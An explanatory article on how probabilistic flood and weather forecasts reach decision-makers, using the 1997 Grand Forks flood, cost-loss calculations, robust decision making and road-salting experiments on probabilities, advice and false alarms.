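# Communicating probabilistic multi-scenario forecasts to decision-makers

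## What a probabilistic forecast is and how it reaches a decision

A probabilistic forecast gives several possible outcomes and the chance of each. A deterministic forecast gives a single outcome without a probability, such as a river crest of 49 feet or rain on Saturday. Weather and flood services used mainly deterministic forecasts for most of their history, but have moved towards probabilities over about the past three decades. A forecaster may also describe a few scenarios, the damage each would do and the precautions people should take. Most research on communicating these forecasts comes from meteorology and the study of natural hazards, with some from psychology. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence have adopted much the same format.

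### The flood at Grand Forks

In February 1997 the US National Weather Service expected a severe snowmelt flood on the Red River of the North, which separates Grand Forks, North Dakota, from East Grand Forks, Minnesota. On 27 February it published two possible crests for the river gauge there, 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and 49.0 feet if a normal amount did. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet. The agency's dated log shows that it kept the 49-foot figure for more than six weeks, through a blizzard on 5 and 6 April. It forecast a crest of 50 feet on 14 April and raised the forecast in steps to 54 feet by the evening of 18 April. Levees on both sides of the river failed when the water at the gauge was between 51.6 and 53.0 feet high.

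The river crested at 54.35 feet, 5.35 feet above the outlook, according to *Forecasting Methodology*, a chapter of the National Weather Service's own review. The outlook came within one or two feet at the other forecast points on the river. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) recalled ten years later that the flood drove most of the two cities' 60,000 people from their homes. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* put the damage in and around the two cities at $3.6 billion and attributed no deaths directly to the flooding.

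The 49-foot figure did not show how often the river goes higher. *Service Delivery*, the chapter of the National Weather Service's review on how people used the forecasts, lists 12 outlooks for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1997. The river equalled or passed the higher of the two published figures in 6 of the 12 cases, so 49 feet was roughly a median, with about an even chance of a higher crest. Many users took the two published figures, 47.5 and 49 feet, as the minimum and maximum. When the agency moved from outlooks to crest forecasts, some users took the forecast crest as a maximum, and those who allowed for error put it at 2 to 10% of the crest, or one to five feet on a 50-foot forecast. The 49-foot figure also reassured people because it was only 0.2 feet above a flood that the city had survived, and it seemed more certain than it was because the agency repeated it for weeks.

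According to one entry in the log, the forecast of a 49-foot crest assumed normal precipitation. By 6 April the blizzard had already brought more than the normal amount, so forecasters dropped the condition from the wording but kept the 49-foot figure.

Ken Vein, the city engineer, said in May 1997 that "with proper advance notice we could have protected the city to almost any elevation". He was speaking of knowing the crest in advance, which nobody could have told him. *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty*, a chapter of a 2006 report from the US National Research Council, quotes him and also cites Roger Pielke's finding that the actual crest was within the expected error of such a forecast. The council claims only that a fuller forecast "may have led" to better decisions, and that caution seems right. When the survey team asked users what they wanted instead, some asked for a range, others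 asked for a single best estimate, and some said they would like a range but would use only its highest value.

### How model runs become a probability

Weather probabilities usually come from an ensemble forecast, a set of model runs that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model used. Ken Mylne of the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, explains the procedure in the Royal Meteorological Society's *How to interpret an ensemble forecast*. Forecasters begin with their best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. They change it slightly, within its likely margin of error, and run the model again from each altered start, typically 20 to 50 times. Each run is called an ensemble member. The forecast is fairly certain where the members stay close together and less certain where they spread apart. Occasionally the members split into two groups, and their average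 may then describe weather that hardly any of them predict.

The raw probability of an event is the share of ensemble members that predict it. If 15 of 50 members take a river above 52 feet, the raw probability is 15/50, or 30%. With 50 members, this probability can only change in steps of two percentage points, and an event that no member predicts can still happen. An event with a true chance of 5% will appear in none of the 50 members about once in every 13 forecasts (0.95 to the power of 50 is 0.077).

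River forecasters can also build an ensemble from past weather. They start the model with today's snow and soil conditions and run it forward once for each year on record, using that year's weather. The National Weather Service was using this method in the Des Moines basin in 1997, but the older model on the Red River could not support it, and readers of the forecast there had to guess how likely the river was to reach a given level. By 2009 the Red River had such an outlook, and MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo.

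However, an ensemble covers only the uncertainties its designers vary, and much of the error at Grand Forks came from other sources. Forecasters convert a river's flow to a height using a curve fitted to past measurements, and nobody had measured a flood this high. The agency's later analysis traced about 3.8 feet of error to this conversion and related effects, including 2.0 feet from the river's very gentle slope and 0.8 feet from bridges. If forecasters had run fifty years of weather through the same faulty curve, every resulting height would have been too low for a given flow. A record of past forecast errors might have worked better, and the survey team recommended that forecasters look into deriving probabilities from one. Mylne acknowledges that error statistics of this kind are much cheaper than an ensemble. The ensemble's advantage is that its spread changes from day to day, so forecasters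 can use it to distinguish a predictable week from an unpredictable one.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, means that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. Sharpness means that a forecaster's probabilities tend to be near 0 or 100%. Suppose three services forecast whether a river will pass flood level on the same 100 occasions, and it does so on 30 of them.

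| Service | Forecasts | Floods that followed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all 100 occasions | 30 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% on 20 occasions, 15% on 80 | 18 and 12 | 0.12 |
| C | 100% on 20 occasions, 0% on 80 | 18 and 12 | 0.14 |

Services A and B are both calibrated. A is of little use because its forecast never changes, whereas B picks out the 20 dangerous occasions. C is the sharpest of the three but is badly calibrated, since 12 floods occurred when it had forecast no chance of one. The Brier score in the last column combines calibration and sharpness, and lower scores are better. It is the average, over all occasions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a flood, 0 for none). For A this gives (30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.21.

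Raw ensembles tend to be overconfident when their members are too similar. Mylne (2025), in *30 years Exploiting Ensemble Weather Forecasts at the Met Office*, lists insufficient spread as a continuing problem for the high-resolution ensembles that forecast local weather. Gill, Rubiera and colleagues (2008), in guidelines for the World Meteorological Organization, tell weather services to check ensemble probabilities against what happened and correct them where necessary. A correction can shift an ensemble that runs too wet or too warm, and can widen or narrow its spread. Sop, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of including AI weather models within a multi-model probabilistic blend*, are testing whether to make corrections before or after combining several models.

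The check needs many past cases, but extreme events are rare. The 6 exceedances in 12 outlooks at East Grand Forks are consistent with a true rate of 50%, but also with almost any rate between 20% and 80% (the 95% confidence interval).

### One message in four stages

A probability, a scenario, an impact and a piece of advice answer different questions. Take an imaginary town with levees 52 feet high. A forecaster could begin with a probability alone:

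> There is a 30% chance that the river will rise above 52 feet by Sunday night.

This defines the event and the deadline, and gives the odds. It doesn't explain how such a flood would come about. A scenario does:

> That would happen if warm rain fell on the snow while ice still blocked the river downstream. It is more likely (70%) that the snow will melt slowly and the river will stay below 52 feet.

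Each of these is a weighted scenario, a described course of events with a stated probability. The 1997 outlook gave two conditional crest forecasts, one for no further precipitation and one for a normal amount, but no probabilities, so readers had to estimate the odds themselves. Precipitation turned out to be above normal, which neither scenario covered.

> Above 52 feet, water would pour over the levee at Mill Street, flood about 400 houses and close both bridges.

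This sentence makes the message an impact-based warning. Writing it requires local information that a river model doesn't include. In 1997 the National Weather Service's reference sheet for East Grand Forks did not describe the city's five bridges, apart from a note that the railway bridge goes out of use at 50 feet.

> If you live east of Mill Street, move your car and medicines to high ground by noon on Friday, and leave when the sirens sound.

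The last stage is action advice. Its writer has decided that a 30% chance justifies the trouble of moving a car, a judgement that readers make for themselves in the first three stages.

### From the model to the action

A forecaster interprets the model's output and puts it into a message for a decision-maker, who then decides what action to take. *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a paper on the Grand Forks flood disaster, divides the warning system in much the same way and looks for breakdowns within each part and in the communication between them.

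A forecast can change a lot between the model and the decision, as the 1997 log shows. On 3 April the river model indicated a crest well below 49 feet, but the forecasters were reluctant to lower their figure. Two weeks later they were raising it by half a foot or a foot at a time, which encouraged the people on the levees to add "just one more foot" until it was too late to move crews and materials to where they could still save something. The US Army Corps of Engineers didn't keep to the official forecast. On 16 April, when that forecast was 50 feet, it alerted its field staff to raise the levees to 54.

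Researchers measure different things at different links. For the model and the forecaster, they compare forecasts with events, as in the table above. For the message, they test understanding, for instance by asking what a "30% chance of rain" refers to, and trust, usually by asking people to rate the forecast or its source. For the decision-maker, they often measure intention, which is what people say they would do in a described situation. To measure action, researchers have to observe what people did or reconstruct it from records. The outcome is the harm or cost that followed, compared with what would have followed otherwise. It is the hardest to establish because the comparison case never happened.

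Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the next. The February outlook at Grand Forks led to action when the Corps used it to justify $8 million for early flood defences, but the water still came over them.

### Who decides

Householders usually have a few simple options, such as moving belongings, leaving or staying, and they face serious floods too rarely to learn from practice. Emergency managers can act in steps, first putting crews on standby and later evacuating, and Gill and colleagues note that these managers need both the worst case and the likely one to plan resources for each. Ministers and mayors decide for other people and answer in public for both needless evacuations and missed disasters. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction and decision* (Morss and Wahl, 2007) treats the Grand Forks case partly as a conflict of this sort, between the wish for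 a certain forecast and the risk of missing an event. Firms and farmers often make the same choice many times, so they can settle on a rule and check whether it pays.

Gill and colleagues give three examples of how widely the probability that triggers action can vary. A farmer who needs rain to wash in fertiliser waits until the chance of rain reaches 80%. A government food agency starts stockpiling when a seasonal forecast shows only a slightly raised chance of poor rains. An emergency service begins to evacuate a community at a 10% chance of destructive cyclone winds, and should expect those winds in only one of every ten such evacuations. All three may be right, because the probability at which it makes sense to act depends on what protection costs and what it would save (the cost-loss ratio). A forecaster who announces only "rain" or "no rain" applies a single threshold to users who may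 need different ones.

### How weather services moved towards probabilities

As early as 1906, W. E. Cooke proposed that forecasters attach a number from 1 to 5 to each statement to show their confidence in it. Ensembles later made more exact statements of confidence possible. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced its medium-range ensemble in 1992, and the Met Office conceived its own short-range system in 2002. For years, both used their ensembles to supplement a more detailed single run.

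Public forecasts changed more slowly. The National Research Council found in 2006 that most of them contained "little or no useful uncertainty information", and that people had their own informal ways of guessing how wrong a forecast might be. The council recommended that the National Weather Service rebuild its main public forecasting system to estimate and communicate uncertainty for most weather variables.

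In 2026, the Met Office argued in a two-part review of 25 years of research, written by Mylne, that ensembles should come first because they predict better than single runs, even when the single run has finer detail. It also argued that fear of confusing the public is no reason to hold back, a point it made when announcing the review. The Met Office planned to make an ensemble its primary UK model from 2026, and LBC's *Met Office makes major change to how public can see weather forecasts* (2026) reported that 14-day public forecasts would follow later in the year.

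The claim about skill rests on years of comparing forecasts with the weather. The claim about the public is harder to assess, and it comes from a scientist who has spent his career building ensembles. In *Bridging the gap between ensemble forecasting and end-user needs for decision-making*, Ponzano, Joly and colleagues (2025) agree that ensembles are more informative but report that many users struggle to interpret them. In an earlier review, *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, Mylne (2023) relies on a literature survey by Ripberger and colleagues, who found that in nearly all the studies they examined, people given probabilities make better decisions, have more trust "and/or" show more understanding. These are three separate measures, so a study that finds an improvement in one may report nothing on the others.

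## How a probability becomes a reason to act

### The cost-loss rule

A council can put up temporary flood barriers for £20,000, and they will prevent £100,000 of damage if the river floods. In tonight's ensemble, 15 of the 50 members show a flood, which gives a probability of 30%. If the council puts the barriers up, it pays £20,000 whether or not the river floods. If it doesn't, it has a 30% chance of losing £100,000, an average loss of £30,000. Putting them up is therefore £10,000 cheaper on average.

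In general, suppose protection costs C and avoids a loss L, and the event has probability p. Acting costs C every time and not acting costs pL on average, so acting is cheaper on average when pL > C, or p > C/L. The council's cost-loss ratio, C/L, is 20,000/100,000, so its action threshold is 20%. Meteorologists have used this model for about a century. *Predictability and economic value*, by ECMWF's David Richardson, traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström.

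The rule lowers costs only on average. On ten nights with a 30% forecast, a council that always acts spends £200,000, while one that never acts can expect to lose £300,000. The council that acts will put up its barriers unnecessarily on about seven of the ten nights, even though it decided correctly each time. The rule can also be used to infer from a threshold how an organisation weighs the cost of acting against the harm prevented. An emergency service that evacuates at a 10% chance of destructive winds is treating an evacuation as a tenth as costly as the harm it prevents.

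### What a forecast is worth

Potential economic value is the share of the possible saving that a forecast delivers:

V = (E_climate − E_forecast) / (E_climate − E_perfect)

Each E is an average expense per occasion. E_climate is the expense of a user who knows only how often floods happen, and so always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. E_perfect is the expense of a user with a perfect forecast, who protects only when a flood is coming. A value of 1 means the forecast is as good as a perfect one, 0 means it is no better than having no forecast, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore it.

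Suppose a river service issues three different probabilities over 100 occasions.

| Forecast probability | Occasions | Floods that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 |
| 30% | 30 | 9 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |

The forecasts are calibrated. The council's threshold is 20%, so it puts up barriers on the 50 occasions when the forecast is 30% or 80%.

| | Flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers up | 25 hits | 25 false alarms |
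| Barriers down | 5 misses | 45 correct decisions not to act |

Hits and false alarms each cost £20,000 and misses cost £100,000, so E_forecast is (25 × 20,000 + 25 × 20,000 + 5 × 100,000) / 100 = £15,000. Without a forecast, the council would always put up its barriers, because that costs £20,000 each time, while never putting them up would cost £30,000 on average. With a perfect forecast, it would spend £20,000 on only 30 occasions in 100, an average of £6,000. V is therefore (20,000 − 15,000) / (20,000 − 6,000), or 0.36.

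The value is "potential" because it assumes that the user has picked the best threshold. The Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) notes that users have to choose a threshold from past performance, and that they may gain less if conditions change or the past sample was too small. For flood warnings, *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning* (Verkade and Werner, 2011) combines this measure with a model of expected annual damage to estimate how much an imperfect warning system reduces flood risk.

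### Why one warning cannot suit everyone

Suppose the river service issued only a yes-or-no warning, once the probability reached either 20% or 50%. Two more users also stand to lose £100,000 each. A warehouse can move its stock upstairs for £5,000, and a factory can avoid damage by shutting down for a day, which would cost £60,000. The last three columns give the value V to each user.

| User | C/L | Warning issued at 20% or more | Warning issued at 50% or more | Probability, with the user's own threshold |
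|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 5% | −0.71 | −2.86 | 0 |
| Council | 20% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Factory | 60% | −0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The lower warning threshold suits the council but makes the factory shut down too often. The higher one suits the factory but more than halves the council's benefit. Both warning thresholds harm the warehouse, which should move its stock every time because even the lowest forecast, 10%, is above its own threshold. Receiving the probability instead leaves the warehouse no better or worse off than having no forecast.

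Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, use a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell to prove the general result for farmers. If a forecast is calibrated, every user does at least as well on average with the probabilities as with a yes-or-no message made from them. This is because anyone who has the probability can work out what the message would have been and act on it, so the extra detail can only add options.

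The proof assumes that users understand the probability and choose the best action given what they know, but real users do less well. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) summarises earlier experiments in which probabilities improved decisions, but not by as much as they could have.

Richardson compared a single run with ensemble probabilities, using ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in a day for the winter of 2001–02. The single run had up to about 40% of the value of a perfect forecast for users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3, and no value for those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble probabilities were worth more to all users and had value for a much wider range of them. The few real ratios he could find were all below 0.2: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft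 and 0.125 for gritting roads. But those users care about other kinds of weather, and the range of ratios for which a forecast has value depends on how common the event is, so the 0.2 limit may not apply to them.

The Brier score can also understate a forecast's value to users with low cost-loss ratios. Richardson shows that the Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over always forecasting the average frequency, equals the total value to a population of users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For rain above 20 mm in a day, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the skill score was 0.06, yet the users who gained most got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. A service that judged its ensemble by the Brier score alone might have dropped a forecast that was very useful to people who could protect themselves cheaply against a large loss.

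### When a changed decision counts as a benefit

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry used a system built by Aitken and colleagues to send 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when the monsoon rains would begin. Farmers who plant before the continuous rains arrive may lose the crop. How much risk they can take depends on their irrigation, seed and other income, which forecasters cannot see, so the team sent probabilities and left the decision to the farmers.

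A probability forecast can improve on a yes-or-no message more easily than on what farmers already know. For example, a forecast that always gives a 30% chance of flooding may be calibrated, but a resident who sees the river at the top of its banks is worse off for believing it. Aitken and colleagues therefore add the condition that, if some farmers take forecasts at face value, the forecast must include the information that farmers assume it includes.

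In forecasting the start of the monsoon, the most important information is that the rains haven't started yet. In one area of India, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that they will begin in the week after 26 June. If they haven't begun by that date, the chance rises to 42%. The AI weather models alone could not beat this updated baseline more than a week ahead, so the team combined the two.

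The same paper argues that researchers should test a forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, and that harvests and profits can mislead. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood, farmers pay for precautions, and no flood comes. A trial that season will show that the forecast cost them money, even with thousands of farmers, because they all had the same weather. Only a trial that covers many seasons and regions can average over the cases where a flood came and the cases where it didn't.

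A second difficulty is that farmers may pay to avoid risk. In the paper's example, a farmer without insurance earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. With insurance, the farmer earns 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. Droughts happen in one year in ten. The farmer values income by its square root, so going from 0 to 16 matters much more than going from 81 to 100.

Without a forecast, the farmer's best choice is to skip the insurance, which gives an average income of 90 and an average utility of 9. With a forecast that identifies the one year in five when the chance of drought is 50%, the farmer insures only in those years. Average utility rises to 9.3, while average income falls slightly, to 89.7. The forecast would therefore appear harmful in a study that measured only income.

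Under the paper's assumptions, at least as many farmers benefit as can be expected to change a decision after any one forecast. Decisions are also less noisy than harvests, so a smaller trial can detect a change in them. Richardson (2017), in *Ensemble forecast products*, makes the weaker claim that a forecast has value only if someone acts differently because of it.

Whether a changed decision shows that a forecast helped depends heavily on how well calibrated the forecast was and whether people understood it. An overconfident or misread forecast can also change farmers' decisions, possibly for the worse. Nor does a changed decision show how much anyone gained. Judging forecasts by whether they change decisions makes sense for a service that has already checked its calibration and tested its wording, but elsewhere a changed decision shows only that people acted.

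### Relaxing the assumptions

The council's calculation assumes that the council knows the loss, has only one all-or-nothing action, must decide tonight, cares only about the average cost and will face no blame.

A rough figure for the loss is often enough. At a 30% probability, the barriers pay for themselves if they would prevent more than about £67,000 of damage, so the council doesn't need to settle whether the loss would be £80,000 or £150,000. For harm that has no market price, Richardson suggests asking users to choose between a guaranteed middling outcome, such as paying for protection, and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Their action threshold is the chance of the worst outcome at which they have no preference between the two options.

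Partial protection raises the threshold. In general, a user should act when the probability exceeds

(extra cost if no flood comes) / (extra cost if no flood comes + net saving if one does)

If the barriers stopped only half the damage, the net saving in a flood would be £30,000, and the threshold would rise to 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. The council should then leave them in the depot at a 30% chance of flooding. The threshold falls when the council can partly undo an action. If it hired full-strength barriers and got half its money back whenever the river stayed low, the threshold would be 10/(10 + 80), or about 11%.

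Risk aversion also lowers the probability at which a user acts. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse and will pay for protection at probabilities below C/L to avoid a loss that would hurt them badly. If the council had only £100,000 in reserve and, like the farmer, valued money by its square root, it would act at about 11% instead of 20%.

Blame can raise or lower the probability at which officials act. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* uses a model built from the tracks of past Atlantic storms to estimate how missed hurricanes trade off against needless evacuations. It concludes that officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places.

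False alarms matter more if they make people ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modify the cost-loss model so that the share of people who comply depends on the false alarm rate, and therefore on the warning threshold. In the river service's case, suppose residents as a group face the same costs and losses as the council. If everyone obeyed, warning at 20% would cost them £15,000 per occasion on average, and warning at 50% would cost £18,000. But half of the warnings at 20% are false alarms, compared with one in five at 50%. If only half the residents obeyed the more frequent warnings and nine in ten obeyed the rarer ones, the average cost would be £22,500 at the 20% threshold and £19,200 at the 50% threshold, so the higher threshold would be better.

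The compliance rates here are invented, and the result depends on them. Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson have tried to include such effects in an economic model of hurricane forecasts. According to PreventionWeb's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?*, the model counts property damage, injuries, evacuations and the long-term cost of lost public trust.

### What waiting is worth

The simple rule also does not account for the option of waiting for the next forecast. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the model to the organiser of a Saturday outdoor event, who can cancel cheaply on Thursday or pay more to cancel on Friday, when the forecast is better. Similarly, the council can put up its barriers tonight for £20,000, or wait until tomorrow and pay £25,000, including overtime.

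Tonight's probability is 30%. Suppose the council knows from experience that tomorrow's forecast will either rise to 80% or fall to 5%. For the forecasts to be consistent, the chance of a rise must be one in three, since 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 5% = 30%. If the forecast rises, the council will put up the barriers for £25,000. If it falls, the council will leave them down and accept a 5% chance of losing £100,000. The average cost of waiting is

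1/3 × 25,000 + 2/3 × 0.05 × 100,000 = £11,700

This is well below the £20,000 cost of acting tonight, even though 30% is above the council's threshold. Waiting would remain cheaper until the price of barriers tomorrow reached £50,000. But waiting would be a mistake if the next forecast was unlikely to differ much from tonight's, because the council would then pay £5,000 more for the same barriers.

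Acting in stages can make it possible to wait. If the council had to pay £2,000 for a standby crew tonight to be able to put up barriers tomorrow, its average cost would be £13,700, still a large saving.

Jewson and colleagues express the general rule with two probabilities. The first is the chance, as of Thursday, that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser cancel. The second is the chance of bad weather if Friday's forecast isn't that bad. Weather services don't normally publish either one. In tests on real temperature forecasts, this method gave better decisions overall than three simpler methods, although the best of those three beat it in some settings.

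Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, calculated that hypothetical users at Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, would save up to 8% by planning for future forecasts instead of reapplying the simple rule at each update. The gain is modest, and the calculation may be too hard to do while a storm is approaching. *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation* calls the calculation unrealistic in most situations, because it is hard to quantify how the forecasts will change and the costs of delay and false alarms. Organisations can avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing their triggers in advance.

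For decisions over longer periods, Millner and Heyen (2017) ask whether short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones when decision-makers can adjust as new information arrives. The answer matters most where long-run forecasts are poor or disputed.

### When the probabilities are disputed

Suppose a second flood model gives the council a probability of 10% and a third model gives 45%. If all three estimates were above 20%, the council could put up its barriers without deciding which model to believe. Because the estimates fall on both sides of 20%, the council has to compare the possible mistakes. Putting up the barriers wastes £10,000 on average if the true probability is 10%, while leaving them down wastes £25,000 on average if it is 45%. A council that wants to minimise the larger of these two amounts will put up the barriers.

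Where models have a track record, a decision-maker could also rely on the one that has been best calibrated. No such record exists for forecasts of the sea level in 2100 or of the year in which AI reaches a particular capability.

Robust decision making is a method for cases like these. Analysts begin with the possible actions, test each one across many scenarios and look for the conditions in which it fails. They prefer an action that does acceptably in nearly all scenarios, even if it is the best in none. Jewson and colleagues mention a local government that must decide whether to build a coastal flood defence now or wait for better projections. They note that it may be able to build one now and improve it later, probably at a higher price. The table gives invented total costs for such a choice, including construction and flood damage, in millions of pounds.

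| Defence | Small rise in sea level | Medium rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 35 | 90 |
| High wall | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Low wall on foundations that can take a higher one | 15 | 30 | 55 |

The extendable wall is never more than £10 million worse than the best choice, while the low wall can be £45 million worse and the high wall £30 million worse. Analysts can also work out which probabilities would favour a different wall. With these costs, the extendable wall has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of a large rise is between 12.5% and 50%, however the rest is divided between small and medium rises. Two experts who put the chance of a large rise at 15% and 45% should therefore still build the same wall.

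Minimising the average cost works better when forecasts are calibrated and decisions recur. Over the river service's 100 occasions, a council that prepared for the worst every time would pay £20,000 per occasion instead of £15,000. Giving a range of probabilities is more honest when good models disagree, and it shows whether the disagreement affects the decision, but it may leave the decision-maker without an answer.

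Robust decision making suits large, one-off choices with long-lasting effects, especially when the people involved can't agree on the odds. Its results depend on which scenarios and actions the analysts include. If they added a rise so extreme that only the high wall would hold, the extendable wall might look reckless. Leaving that scenario out as too far-fetched would be a judgement about its probability.

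## Whether stating the probability improves decisions and trust

Researchers have mostly tested this with a game about salting roads. The player runs a company that must keep a town's roads free of ice. Each night the player sees a forecast of the lowest temperature and decides whether to pay for salt. If the roads freeze without salt, the company pays a fine much larger than the cost of salting. The cost-loss rule gives the best decision for each night, so researchers can measure how far players fall short of it.

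### The road-salting experiments

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) had 51 students at Pennsylvania State University play three games of 30 nights each. Players began each game with 30,000 tokens. Salt cost 1,000 tokens, and the fine ranged from 2,000 on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday, so the probability at which salting paid off ranged from 50% down to 10%. The researchers picked one game at random and paid each player a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left at the end of that game.

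One group saw only the temperature forecast and knew that its error averaged about 2°F. A second group also saw the expected error for that particular night, and a third saw both the expected error and the probability of freezing. The researchers scored each decision by what it would earn on average, given the true probability of freezing. The first group's expected profit was 14,180 tokens per game, the second's was 15,590 and the third's 15,840. The second and third groups also took about 30% less risk, measured by the variance of their profits.

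The gain was worth about $1.50 a game. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, and no participant saw the probability without the expected error. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to know how uncertain tonight's forecast is, but it does not show that a percentage is the best way to express that uncertainty.

The three groups won almost the same number of tokens (14,530, 14,530 and 14,690), and in the last game the players with the most information won the fewest. Every player faced the same 90 nights of weather, so luck did not average out between the groups.

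Roulston and colleagues plot the best possible profit on a graph without giving the number. Later experiments at the University of Washington, reported by Joslyn and LeClerc in 2012, measure more clearly how far players fell short of the best result. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) describes them in full. In the first, 304 psychology students played 120 nights each. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and the fine for not salting before a freeze was $6,000, so players should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. Half the forecasts had an average error of 3.3°F, and the other half had twice that.

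The table covers the 150 players in the analysis who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The cost columns show the average nightly cost of their decisions above the lowest possible.

| What players saw | Excess cost, smaller errors | Excess cost, larger errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice on whether to salt | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
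| Temperature and "20% chance" | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and "20 out of 100 days like this" | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Showing players the probability cut the excess cost by about a third. Averaged over both kinds of forecast, players given a percentage and players given only a temperature differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Players did about equally well with a percentage or a frequency.

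However, a player who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have beaten the average of every group. That cost $1,000 a night, only $76 more than the best possible strategy when errors were small. When errors were large, the chance of freezing never fell below 26%, so salting every night was the best strategy.

The design of the game explains some of this. Even an ideal user of the more accurate forecasts could save only about a tenth of what a perfect forecast would have saved. LeClerc attributes the players' gambling to a general tendency to take risks when all the options are losses, but the payment rule also encouraged it. Players received a dollar for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000. Salting every night left them with exactly $24,000, so it earned them nothing, and they lost nothing by finishing below that figure.

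Players who saw a percentage were better at leaving the roads unsalted when the risk was low. When the chance of freezing was just under 17%, they salted unnecessarily 10% of the time, compared with 30% for players who saw only a temperature. But when it was just over 17%, they failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for the temperature-only players. The few who described a probability threshold put it at 31% on average, and only 2 of the 155 players who saw a percentage or a frequency mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the fine. A 20% chance apparently seemed too small to act on. This is a serious limitation for hazard warnings, because the most destructive events often justify action when their probability is only 10 or 20%.

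LeClerc later tried telling people how likely a rare, extreme frost was compared with usual. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, these ratios tended to make people take precautions whenever the frost was more likely than usual. This helps only when the precautions are worth their cost.

### Probability, advice or both

In the first experiment, an imaginary computer system recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 17%. Following it would have been the best decision every night, but on average players followed it for three nights and then stopped. Of its 42 recommendations to salt during the more accurate forecasts, 25 came before nights when the temperature stayed above freezing, so players probably thought it was wasting their money.

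LeClerc then tested whether an explanation would help. Some of the 164 players in the second analysis read how the system calculated its threshold, and others read that following its advice would give better results in the long run, with a coin-tossing example. Neither explanation significantly changed the players' costs or their trust. Advice did reduce errors on nights close to the threshold, when players who received it without an explanation made the wrong choice 35% of the time, compared with 41% for players without advice.

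A third experiment, with 170 players in the analysis, combined advice with a probability. Decisions cost $1,034 a night on average with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with only a temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but no group in this experiment saw a probability without advice. Comparing players across experiments is unreliable because the temperature-only groups in the second and third experiments differed by $27 a night despite having the same information and weather. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference abstract about the same line of research, reports that adding advice to a probability brought no further improvement.

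Combining advice with a percentage also did not eliminate the reluctance to act at low probabilities. Just above the threshold, players given both left the roads unsalted 60% of the time, compared with 55% for players who saw only a temperature. The experiments support adding a probability to advice, but they do not show whether advice improves on a probability alone. They also tested only advice from an unfamiliar computer system, given to players who could check each morning whether it had been right, so the results may not apply to something like a mayor's evacuation order.

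### False alarms

Roulston and Smith's case for warning less often depends on how strongly people react to false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured that reaction with a new version of the salting game. The fine was $5,000, which put the best threshold for salting at 20%. The computer system recommended salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, depending on the group, and half the players who got advice also saw the probability. LeClerc's dissertation gives the results for 354 players, who each played 60 nights.

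| Threshold for advising salt | False alarms as a share of warnings | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

The lowest possible cost was $920, and players without advice or a probability spent $1,084. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on cost, trust or compliance. Adding the probability at the 20% threshold removed 45% of the excess cost and significantly increased compliance. Trust also rose slightly, but that could have been due to chance.

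There was some sign of a cry-wolf effect at the 10% threshold, where the system recommended salt on 56 of the 60 nights. Players who saw only its advice did no better than players without advice, although following it every time would have cost them only $962. At the 40% threshold, players were right to disregard some of the advice, because following it exactly would have cost $1,137.

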